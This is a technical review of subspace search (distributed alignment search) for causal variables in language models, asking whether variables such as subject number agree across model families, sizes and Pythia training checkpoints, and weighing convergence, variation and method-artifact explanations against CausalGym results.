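# Consistency of causal variables found by subspace search across language model families, sizes and training checkpoints

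## How a causal variable is found in a subspace, and what it means for two models to agree

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Some of this research searches language models for causal variables. A causal variable is a quantity in a simple, human-readable account of a task, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, that the researcher expects to have a counterpart inside the network. The usual method is subspace search. Researchers find a few directions in the model's internal state, replace the values along them with the values from a different sentence, and check whether this changes the output as changing the variable would.

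A subspace found this way is specific to one model. Finding it doesn't establish whether a model from another laboratory has the same variable, whether the variable sits at a similar depth and takes up a similar number of dimensions there, or when in training it first appears. If such findings generalize, researchers can use an explanation of a small open model as a partial guide to a large one; otherwise, they have to analyze every new model from scratch.

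### A causal model of a task, and where to look for it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token position and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, and the running total is called the residual stream.

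The experiments in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for methods that look for causal variables, rely on a consequence of this design. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, so any feature of the input that influences the output must be present in the stream after every layer, at one or more token positions. The places to search are therefore the combinations of a layer and a token position, which are called sites.

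One of the benchmark's 29 tasks is subject-verb agreement with another noun between the subject and the verb. A competent model continues "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A causal model of this task has an input (the words), one intermediate variable (whether the subject is plural), an output (the verb), and a rule that determines each variable from the ones before it.

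In another possible causal model, the verb copies the number of the nearest noun. That model predicts "are" after "The author near the senators", so the language model's answers are enough to rule it out. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether the network has an internal state that plays the role of "the subject is plural". It might instead store which verb form goes with each noun, and get every sentence right without any general representation of number.

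### Swapping part of one run into another

An interchange intervention tests for such a state directly. The researcher runs the network on a source input, such as "The authors near the senators", and records the state at a chosen site. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, "The author near the senators", replaces the state at the same site with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers run normally. In the causal model, setting the variable to "plural" for the singular sentence changes the predicted verb to "are". If the network also switches to "are", something at that site has the effect that the causal model assigns to the variable.

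Swapping the whole vector is an imprecise test because the vector at "authors" also carries which noun it is, among other things. Swapping a few individual neurons (single coordinates of the vector) is narrower, but it can miss a variable that is present. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two rotated numbers add up to more than 1.8. It gets all four cases right.

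A swap can test whether the network stores p as an intermediate variable. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Since q is already 1, setting p to 1 should give "true". Swapping the first hidden neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false". If we instead undo the 20-degree rotation, swap the first coordinate, and rotate back, the sum becomes 1.88 and the output is "true". The network does have a variable for p, but its direction runs across both neurons, so swapping only the first one failed to set it.

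### Distributed alignment search

The right rotation is obvious from the weights in that toy network, but it is not known in a language model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same work, learns the rotation by gradient descent.

Take the simplest case, a single direction. Let h_base and h_source be the vectors at the chosen site on the two inputs, and let a be a vector of length 1. The swap is

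h′ = h_base + a aᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The product aᵀ(h_source − h_base) is a single number that measures how far apart the two vectors lie along a. Multiplying a by this number and adding the result to h_base moves h_base that far along a, without changing it in any direction orthogonal to a.

As a two-dimensional example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (−1, −2). Along a, the base has the value 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2.0 and the source has −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2. The difference is −4.2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 4.2·(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.52, −2.36). The new vector has the source's value along a, −2.2. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it keeps the base's value of −1.0 rather than taking the source's value of −0.4, so whatever the model stores in that direction is unchanged.

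For a subspace of k dimensions, a matrix A with k columns takes the place of a. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another:

h′ = h_base + A Aᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The number k is the rank of the swap. If k equals the number of entries in the vector, the formula reduces to swapping the whole vector.

DAS then finds the directions as follows.

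1. The researcher chooses a site and a rank, and starts from random directions.
2. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout, so that only the directions can change.
3. For each training pair, the model runs on the base input with the swap in place. The loss is −log p(y_source), where y_source is the answer that belongs to the source input ("are", in the example) and p is the probability the model now gives it.
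4. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to lower the total loss, keeping them orthonormal.
5. The researcher tests the finished directions on sentence pairs that played no part in the training.

The search can require very little data and training. Arora and colleagues sample 200 sentence pairs per task from templates and use each in both directions, singular to plural and plural to singular, for 400 training examples. They train for 100 gradient steps, then test on another 50 pairs, also used in both directions, that don't overlap with the training pairs. They repeat this for every layer and for the last token of every region of the sentence. This gives a grid of scores for each task, showing where in the model a swap works.

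The held-out test matters because the search is fitted using the answers it is supposed to produce. But DAS can succeed to some degree even where no mechanism exists, so the test isn't a complete safeguard.

In the original method, the researcher sets the rank by hand. For one experiment on BERT, an earlier language model with vectors of length 768, Geiger and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the rank during training. It learns a full rotation of the vector together with adjustable boundaries that set how many of the rotated dimensions belong to each variable. The boundaries start out soft, so that gradient descent can move them, and harden during training until each dimension is either fully swapped or not swapped at all.

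All these versions are limited to re-expressing the model's state by a rotation, which is a linear operation, before swapping part of it. The function that re-expresses the state is called an alignment map, and an interchange intervention does not require it to be linear. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the mathematical theory behind these methods in *Causal Abstraction*. They state that rotations suffice if networks represent concepts as linear subspaces, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. If that hypothesis fails for some variable, the search may need a non-linear map to find it. They cite such a case, found in 2024 in simple recurrent networks.

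### Scoring a swap

One of two common measures of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. If 93 of 100 swaps change "is" to "are", or "are" to "is", as predicted, the IIA is 0.93.

IIA is useful for comparing rival hypotheses about the same network. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A subspace search for two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons for the same two variables reached at most 0.60. When they searched for a variable that stores the identity of the first object, IIA in the same layer stayed near 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

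As that last figure shows, the baseline IIA is seldom zero. Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, while it judged whether a price fell between two bounds. The model was right 85% of the time. Variables for "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" gave a best IIA of 0.86. Two other hypotheses, one about the midpoint of the range and one about the range as a whole, peaked at 0.70 and 0.72. Random rotations gave about 0.60 for these two hypotheses, and Wu and colleagues rejected both.

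The log odds-ratio, which Arora and colleagues use, measures how far a swap moves the model instead of asking only whether it crossed the line:

log [ p(y_base) / p(y_source) before the swap × p(y_source) / p(y_base) after the swap ]

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 on the base sentence before the swap, and gives "is" 0.1 and "are" 0.5 after it. The ratio is (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.5 / 0.1) = 30, and its natural logarithm is about 3.4. A swap with no effect scores 0. A swap that leaves the two words with nearly equal probabilities, 0.33 for "is" and 0.30 for "are", scores about 1.7, although it would count as a failure under IIA.

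Arora and colleagues score a whole model by taking the best-scoring position in each layer and averaging those scores over the layers. On the agreement task with "near the senators", in a model with 14 million parameters, swapping along a single direction learned by DAS scored 3.47, compared with 3.28 for swapping the entire vector and 0.03 for swapping along a random direction. One learned direction was therefore enough to match the effect of the whole vector.

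The log odds-ratio needs care when comparing models, because it has no upper limit and depends on how confident the model was to begin with. Turning odds of 6 to 1 into 1 to 6 scores 3.6, while turning 100 to 1 into 1 to 100 scores 9.2, though both swaps exactly reverse the model's preference. A larger model that makes sharper predictions can therefore score higher without representing the variable any more cleanly.

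### The Pythia suite and the other model families

Much of the work on this question uses Pythia, a suite of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for research on how models change with size and training. The suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues also use two smaller Pythia models, with 14 and 31 million parameters. All sizes were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same public text, in the same order. A second copy of the suite was trained on the same text with near-duplicates removed.

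Each model has 154 public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different steps of training. One was saved before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

No other suite offered this combination when Pythia came out. In Biderman and colleagues' comparison, which counts the checkpoints of the model with the fewest in each suite, GPT-2 had 1, OPT 2, BLOOM 8 and GPT-Neo 30. Pythia was therefore almost the only choice for studying when a variable appears during training and whether it appears at the same time in small and large models.

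The suite also shows why layer numbers can't be compared directly. The one-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the one with 410 million. Researchers therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the model's number of layers. The same layer, the twelfth, falls at very different points in different models:

| Pythia model | Layers | Vector length | Relative depth of layer 12 |
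|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | none |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 1.00 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.75 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.50 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.38 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.38 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.33 |

The Pythia models share their training data, the order of that data and most of their design. This makes them convenient to compare, but it also means that two of them may agree because of what they share. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that different training data might produce different mechanisms.

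A stronger test needs models that separate teams built from separate data. The usual candidates are GPT-2 from OpenAI, Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Mistral from Mistral AI, Gemma from Google and Phi from Microsoft. Recent comparisons use many of the same families. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses 16 models, including GPT-2 variants and recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses one model each from Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. None of these families offers anything close to Pythia's control over training, so researchers can usually compare little besides the finished models.

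### Five things that "the same variable" can mean

Suppose a search finds the variable "the subject is plural" in both a Pythia model and a Llama model. Saying that the two models agree could mean at least five different things, and evidence for one can give no support to another.

The weakest claim of agreement is that the variable exists in both models. This means that each model has a subspace at some site where swaps change the verb as predicted on held-out sentences. Every other kind of agreement requires this one.

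A more specific claim is that the variable is at the same site in both models, meaning the same token position and the same relative depth. Both models can have the variable but at different sites. In each model, the information has to start at the noun, "author" or "authors", and end at the last token before the verb, where the model predicts the verb. One model might move the information between those tokens a third of the way up its layers, and the other two thirds of the way up.

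The way layers are chosen affects what a comparison can show. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes* tests depths from one eighth to seven eighths of each model and keeps the layer where the families' directions are most similar. This is a reasonable way to look for shared directions, but it would be weak evidence that the directions occur at similar depths across families, because the layer was chosen for that similarity in direction.

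Agreement in rank means that the variable needs the same number of dimensions in both models. Here too, the set-up can fix the answer in advance. *CausalGym* swaps one direction in every model it studies, so its results can show that a single direction has a large causal effect in each, but not that a search free to vary the number of directions would have found the same number in every model. Agreement also depends on whether rank is compared as a count or as a share of the space. One direction out of 512 and one out of 5,120 are equal as counts, but their shares differ tenfold.

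The most demanding comparison is between the directions themselves. The vector a from one model can't be compared directly with the vector a from another, because the two often have different numbers of components. Even when the numbers match, two networks can carry out the same computation in differently rotated coordinates. The researcher first needs a change of basis that translates one model's coordinates into the other's, or both into a shared system. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* uses a shared system and measures the angle between the translated directions. If the directions line up, the two models agree on how the variable relates to everything else they represent, which is a much stronger form of agreement than both containing the variable.

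Finally, two models may agree in timing if the variable appears at the same point in training, measured in steps, in tokens or as a fraction of the run. Testing this requires training checkpoints, so the evidence comes mostly from Pythia. Because all Pythia models are trained on the same text in the same order, a variable that appears at step 2,000 in two of them might appear then because of the text that came just before.

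### Universality and the low-rank encoding hypothesis

One of the two general claims behind these comparisons is universality, the claim that independently trained networks learn the same features and mechanisms. This definition doesn't specify which kind of agreement to expect. That capable models all track the subject's number is a much weaker claim than that they do so at matching depths and along matching directions. Two sizes of Pythia also only partly meet the condition of being independently trained.

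The low-rank encoding hypothesis is that a model stores each such causal variable in a linear subspace of very few dimensions. Because it concerns single models, it could be true of every model while universality is false, for example if each network used one direction for number but put it somewhere different. Universality could also hold without low-rank encoding, if all networks shared a mechanism that spread each variable over hundreds of dimensions. "Very few" is also imprecise. Wu and colleagues found that each variable in Alpaca needed 5 to 10% of the space, which is a small fraction, but with vectors of length 4,096 it amounts to about 200 to 400 dimensions for a variable with only two values.

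"Low-rank encoding hypothesis" is a descriptive name, not an established term. The closest published statement is the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all of a language model's information about a concept, such as the number of a verb, lies in a linear subspace. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace this hypothesis to 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues. In Guerner and colleagues' version, the subspace has one dimension fewer than the concept has values, so number, which has two values (singular and plural), should take a single direction.

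Guerner and colleagues tested this hypothesis on GPT-2 and Llama 2, using a standard concept-erasure method to find the direction. If the hypothesis held perfectly, removing the direction would remove all information about grammatical number, and the direction alone would preserve all of it, so both scores would be 1. Removal scored 0.78 in GPT-2 and 0.76 in Llama 2, but preservation scored only 0.52 and 0.55. They could not tell whether the shortfall came from the method used to find the direction or from a model that encodes number in a partly non-linear way. Even so, changing the value along that direction let them control whether either model produced a singular or a plural verb.

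Those results distinguish two senses of "stores". In the strict sense, the subspace contains all of the model's information about the variable, and in both models one direction contains much less than that. DAS tests a looser sense, in which swapping the subspace is enough to change the answer, even if traces of the variable remain elsewhere in the vector.

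## Three views of what agreement between models shows

Suppose subspace search finds a single direction for subject number in a Pythia model, a Llama model and a Qwen model, each time about halfway up the layers. The match has three main explanations. On the convergence view, the models learned the same variable because they had to solve the same problem. On the variation view, they share only what the problem requires, so the matching depth and rank come from similarities in size and training data and would disappear in a more varied set of models. On the instrument view, the search can produce such a direction in almost any network, so much of the agreement comes from the method. These views are not mutually exclusive, and some of the researchers below argue for more than one.

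### Convergence: the same problem produces the same variables

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the best-known form of the universality claim in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to something meaningful in the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their models classified images, and their argument starts from the widely accepted fact that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes at particular angles. They reason that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising for those features to recur across models and connect in the same ways.

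Olah and colleagues' evidence was two kinds of feature, curve detectors and detectors for the border between coarse and fine texture. They found both in several architectures, and in models trained on photographs of places as well as on the more usual photographs of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and pointed out that two features can be highly correlated and still differ in an important way, as a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would. Subspace search has a milder form of this problem, because a swap tests what a direction does as well as what it correlates with. But if every plural noun in the test sentences ends in "s", a direction for the last letter can pass the same swaps as a direction for grammatical number.

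If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, predicts similar structure in language models but says that superposition has made it much harder to find. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

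*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons to expect this. First, every additional task rules out some representations that would have been good enough for fewer tasks, and predicting the next word amounts to many tasks at once. Second, if a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to get close to it than two small ones, which may settle on different approximations. Third, training favors simple solutions, more strongly in bigger models, which keeps them from using their extra capacity on complicated ones. For subject number, the argument would be that tracking one variable is the simplest way to choose the correct verb form in sentences the model has never seen.

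They also prove convergence in an idealized case. Events in the world leave traces in text and in images, and each trace identifies its event exactly. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, up to a constant,

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Here f(a) is the vector the network assigns to observation a, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The right-hand side measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. This quantity depends only on the events, so a text network and an image network learn the same dot products. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ at most by a rotation or a reflection. The proof therefore shows that the networks agree on how items relate to one another, but it doesn't determine the coordinates or which layer holds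 a variable. Huh and colleagues add that it strictly applies only when observations lose no information, a condition that ordinary captions don't meet.

### How the replies narrowed the Platonic hypothesis

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing language models with vision models. For each of 1,024 captioned images, Huh and colleagues listed the ten nearest images in the vision model's space and the ten nearest captions in the language model's space, then measured the overlap between the lists. The lists overlapped more for better language models. The highest score was 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

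In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is too coarse. Among only 1,024 candidates, an item's ten nearest neighbors can be quite dissimilar to it, and two models may agree only because nothing closer is available. When the researchers raised the number of candidates to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model might now pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but not fine structure.

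*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found a different fault. Measures that compare all pairwise similarities at once give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this baseline grows with the ratio of vector length to sample size. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layers, and counted only the alignment above the shuffled scores. The correlation between alignment and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on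 the distances between them. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies the Aristotelian one.

Others dispute how far the agreement extends. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model. More capable models shared more of these links, so agreement on relations extends beyond local neighborhoods. The agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the criteria for alignment in a lattice, with the agreement claimed by the Platonic hypothesis at the top and neighbor overlap near the bottom.

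The hypothesis also has new support from a theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). The theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the solutions are the same up to a rotation. It is unclear whether the theorem covers ordinary language models. Balestriero and LeCun, who proved it, interpret next-token prediction as a version of this training with bad views, according to Kutlu's *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026). Kutlu argues that low alignment scores partly reflect poor measurement. A caption mentions only part of a scene, so the observed score is the true alignment multiplied by a reliability factor, at most 1, for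 each side. Correcting for this changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

These replies are weaker objections to convergence among language models than to convergence between text and images. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same modality stayed high as the number of candidates grew, and Pythia and Llama are both trained on text. But the finding about distances matters if it also applies to pairs of language models, because rotations preserve distances. If distances differ between two models, no rotation can map one model's whole space onto the other's, and a direction for number in one model may not map exactly to the corresponding direction in the other.

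A similarity score over a whole space is weak evidence about one variable. Two models could have matching directions for subject number and differ in most other respects, or match in most respects and differ on subject number. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more general objection, the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. A state that occurs with dogs and some foxes could represent "dog" or "dog or fox", and correlations alone can't determine which. Similar structure in two models therefore doesn't establish that they represent the same thing. The paper suggests a more active, task-based analysis, and interchange interventions are a step toward that.

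### Variation: the problem leaves the details open

A task determines what a model has to compute, but not which layer moves information from the noun to the verb or how many dimensions carry it. On the variation view, those details depend on other factors, and researchers should expect them to differ between models.

Capacity is one such factor, since a Pythia model with 6 layers has less room for intermediate steps than one with 36. Shorter vectors also force features closer together. Olah and colleagues note that a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, though it has exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. How the tokenizer splits text matters as well. If one model reads "authors" as a single token and another reads "author" and then "s", grammatical number becomes available one position later in the second model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge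 that training data may matter too, and that languages other than English might give substantially different results.

Even the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights, can change which parts of a model matter most for a task. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed Pythia models as they learned to use context to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. It compared copies of the 14-million-parameter model that had the same design and read the same text in the same order, but had different seeds. The copies improved along very similar paths, but the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that mattered most were in different layers in different copies. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that a structure found in one model may not reappear when the model is retrained, so researchers can't assume the task has to be done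 that way.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would make two mechanisms "the same". Trott considers their function, position and timing, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in the space of weights or activations. When Trott compared heads that attend to the preceding token across Pythia seeds and sizes, their timing was very consistent and their position much less so. A researcher could therefore cite the same heads as evidence of convergence, based on timing, or of variation, based on position.

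Mechanisms can also vary within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports separate searches for circuits on variants of a single task. One task was indirect object identification, where a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In all three models tested, for some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit could account for the model's behavior on the other variant. Two models might therefore seem to differ only because the researchers tested them on different sentences.

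Rank may also vary between variables. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as linear directions, from a weak one, that they represent only some features this way. Evidence for one feature doesn't establish the claim for another, so finding a single direction for number in every model family would not show how those models store tense or negation.

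The weakness of the variation view is that it can fit almost any result. It becomes testable only when its supporters specify which factor should change which detail. Trott similarly asks researchers to map the design properties of models to the mechanisms that emerge in them.

### The instrument view: some of the agreement belongs to the search

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing a direction, and DAS was the only one that trained on the model's output. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for singular sentences from the average for plural ones, without using the model's predictions. DAS had the largest effect on the output, but it also did well on control tasks, in which the search has to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead of the proper answers. It also had some effect in an untrained Pythia model. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage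 to its access to the output.

The search can find a direction that the network doesn't use for agreement, because the vectors have hundreds or thousands of components and later layers respond in some way to many directions. Gradient descent only has to find a direction along which singular and plural inputs differ, and along which a push makes the desired word more likely.

When researchers apply the same search to several models, some of the agreement comes from the search's settings. If they fix the rank in advance, for example, the ranks will match. The sites must also partly match, because in any network where the noun affects the verb, the path starts at the noun and ends at the final token. Models can differ only in the route between those two tokens and the layers at which the information moves.

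Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the strongest version of this argument in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm unless researchers restrict the alignment map, for example to linear functions. They also cite Méloux and colleagues, who showed that many algorithms can fit the same network. DAS uses a linear map, so the theorem doesn't make its results meaningless. The instrument view also can't easily explain why the search in Alpaca scored two rival hypotheses well below the best ones, since a method that could find any variable in any network should have found those variables too.

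### Where the views are compatible and where they part

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, distinguishes weak from strong universality. In the weak form, models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns but may encode them differently. In the strong form, they also share representations, and detailed findings may transfer more readily between models. Weak universality is compatible with the variation view. Under both views, researchers would expect every model that handles subject-verb agreement well to have a variable for subject number, but its coordinates could differ between models.

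*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) takes the intermediate position that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. After correcting for the rotation, methods that work on activations should transfer better than methods that work on weights. A rotation would explain why models differ in coordinates but not why they differ in rank, since rotating a subspace doesn't change its dimension. The convergence and variation views therefore still conflict on rank, and they also conflict on depth.

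The instrument view is more about the evidence than the models, so it is compatible with either of the other two views. Two models may share a variable even if the search would have reported one whether or not they did. The instrument view conflicts with the others when someone cites a successful search as proof that the models agree.

The three views differ on five questions. Few of the authors address subspace search directly, so most of the predictions below extend their arguments to it. Transfer is the hardest of these tests to pass by accident, as long as researchers fit the translation between the two models on unrelated text. If they fit it using the answers to the task, the translation becomes another search with the same freedom as the original subspace search.

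| Question | Convergence | Variation | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would any network pass? | No, only networks that have learned the task | No, and those that pass may use different mechanisms | Nearly any, including untrained networks and control tasks |
| Is the relative depth the same? | Yes, and more closely in larger models | Often not, even between seeds | The start and end of the path match by construction; the layers between need not |
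| Is the rank the same? | Yes, the same small number in each model | No, it changes with vector length and with the variable | It follows the number of dimensions that the search allows |
| Does the variable appear at the same time? | Yes, after similar amounts of text, even across families | Only where models share data and its order | The search has an effect from step 0, before any learning |
| Does a subspace transfer between models? | Yes, after one general change of coordinates | Seldom, or only with a translation fitted to that variable | Only if fitting the translation uses the answers |

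## Would the search find the variable in any network?

If subspace search could find a variable such as "the subject is plural" in any network, finding it in both Pythia and Llama would not be evidence that the two models have anything in common. In experiments, a search for a single direction has some effect even in a network that has learned nothing, but for some variables, much of the effect in trained models remains after the available controls are applied. A search that uses a flexible non-linear map instead of a single direction can get a perfect score on a network with random weights.

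### The same search on nine sizes of Pythia

CausalGym provides the broadest evidence, because Arora and colleagues ran the same search on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They adapted 28 of its 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammar tests, and the other, on gender agreement, is new. Four tasks are about agreement, like the "author near the senators" example. Seven are about words that need a particular context, such as "any", which can follow "No consultant has shown" but not "The consultant has shown". Six use sentences that are easy to misread at first, four test whether the model detects that a sentence opening with "While" still needs a main clause, and eight involve dependencies between distant words. Every task has a variable with two values and a next word for each value.

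The score averages the result at the best position in each layer, so a search that works in only a few layers scores low. The most useful comparison is between DAS and the linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to distinguish the two kinds of sentence. The swap then uses the direction the classifier relies on. The probe's training doesn't use the model's predictions, so it can't select a direction for its effect on them.

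The control task keeps the sentences and their grouping and changes only the answers. In the gender task, for example, the search must make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Training would not have taught Pythia this pairing, so success on the control task comes mostly from the search. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task at the same site, again taking the best position in each layer and averaging over layers.

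The table gives averages over all 29 tasks. Effects are log odds-ratios. The last column is for swapping the whole vector, which involves no search.

| Pythia model | Task accuracy | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity | Whole-vector effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 62% | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 31M | 74% | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.22 | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| 70M | 77% | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.86 | 2.81 |
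| 160M | 82% | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 410M | 86% | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 4.16 |
| 1B | 86% | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| 1.4B | 88% | 9.58 | 2.99 | 3.48 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| 2.8B | 88% | 8.88 | 2.57 | 3.72 | 4.15 | 4.38 |
| 6.9B | 89% | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 4.20 |

These variables may well become clearer as models grow to about 410M, where accuracy is rising too, but there is little sign of this in larger models. DAS selectivity peaks at 410M and then falls to 2.48, which is lower than at 31M. The probe's selectivity and the whole-vector effect both level off from 410M. Taken by itself, the DAS effect suggests that the variables become much clearer with size, since it rises from 3.94 at 14M to 10.74 at 1B and is still 9.95 at 6.9B.

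We can also work out a minimum for how well DAS did on the control task. A layer's selectivity is the largest gap between the real and control effects at any position, so it is at least as large as the gap at the position where the real task works best. Subtracting selectivity from the real effect therefore gives the minimum control effect at those best positions, which is 2.10 at 14M and 7.47 at 6.9B. In the largest model, DAS could move the odds between "dog" and "give" at least 75% as far as the odds between the right answers.

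A likely reason is that longer vectors give the search more freedom. A direction has 128 numbers in the 14M model and 4,096 in the 6.9B model, while the number of training examples stays at 400. When two models differ in width, the wider one can therefore have a larger DAS effect without representing the variable any better.

### Where the averages mislead

The averages combine tasks with very different DAS results. For subject number with "near the senators", the DAS effect is only slightly larger than the effect of swapping the whole vector. At 6.9B, the two effects are 4.93 and 4.56, and DAS selectivity is 3.58. The DAS effect on this task also changes little with size, ranging from 4.9 to 6.2 in models of 70M and above. In contrast, on one of the tasks with misleading sentences, the 1B model has a DAS effect of 22.09, a whole-vector effect of 3.20 and a selectivity of 6.47. Subject number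 is therefore a safer variable to compare across models than most others in the benchmark.

DAS also has large effects on tasks that a model can't do. One task tests whether a model continues "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever" rather than "never". The 14M model is right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the whole vector has an effect of 0.10, while DAS has an effect of 5.50. Selectivity is only 1.13, so correcting for the control task removes most of this effect.

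A selectivity slightly above zero is not good evidence that a model has the variable. On one of the long-distance tasks, the 160M model is right 50% of the time, and replacing the whole vector has an effect of 0.02. In the earliest layers, replacing the vector of the one word that differs is almost the same as giving the model the other sentence, so an effect near zero means that the model barely distinguishes the two sentences when it chooses between these answers. Yet DAS has an effect of 4.33 and a selectivity of 1.44. This may be because the real answers, "him" and a period, are more plausible continuations than the control answers, "dog" and "give", and so are easier to promote.

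The control words can also distort selectivity in the other direction. In one task, "What the young man did was" should be followed by a verb such as "make", and "What the young man ate was" by "for". In the 1B model, the probe has an effect of 5.59 on this task but a selectivity of 11.38. Selectivity can exceed the effect by that much only if the swap pushed the control words "dog" and "give" strongly the wrong way. This is probably because "give" is a verb, so a swap that makes the model expect a verb also makes "give" more likely. The task inflates the probe's average, but the probe still leads DAS at 1B when this task and a longer version of it are excluded, with an average selectivity of 3.86 against 3.33.

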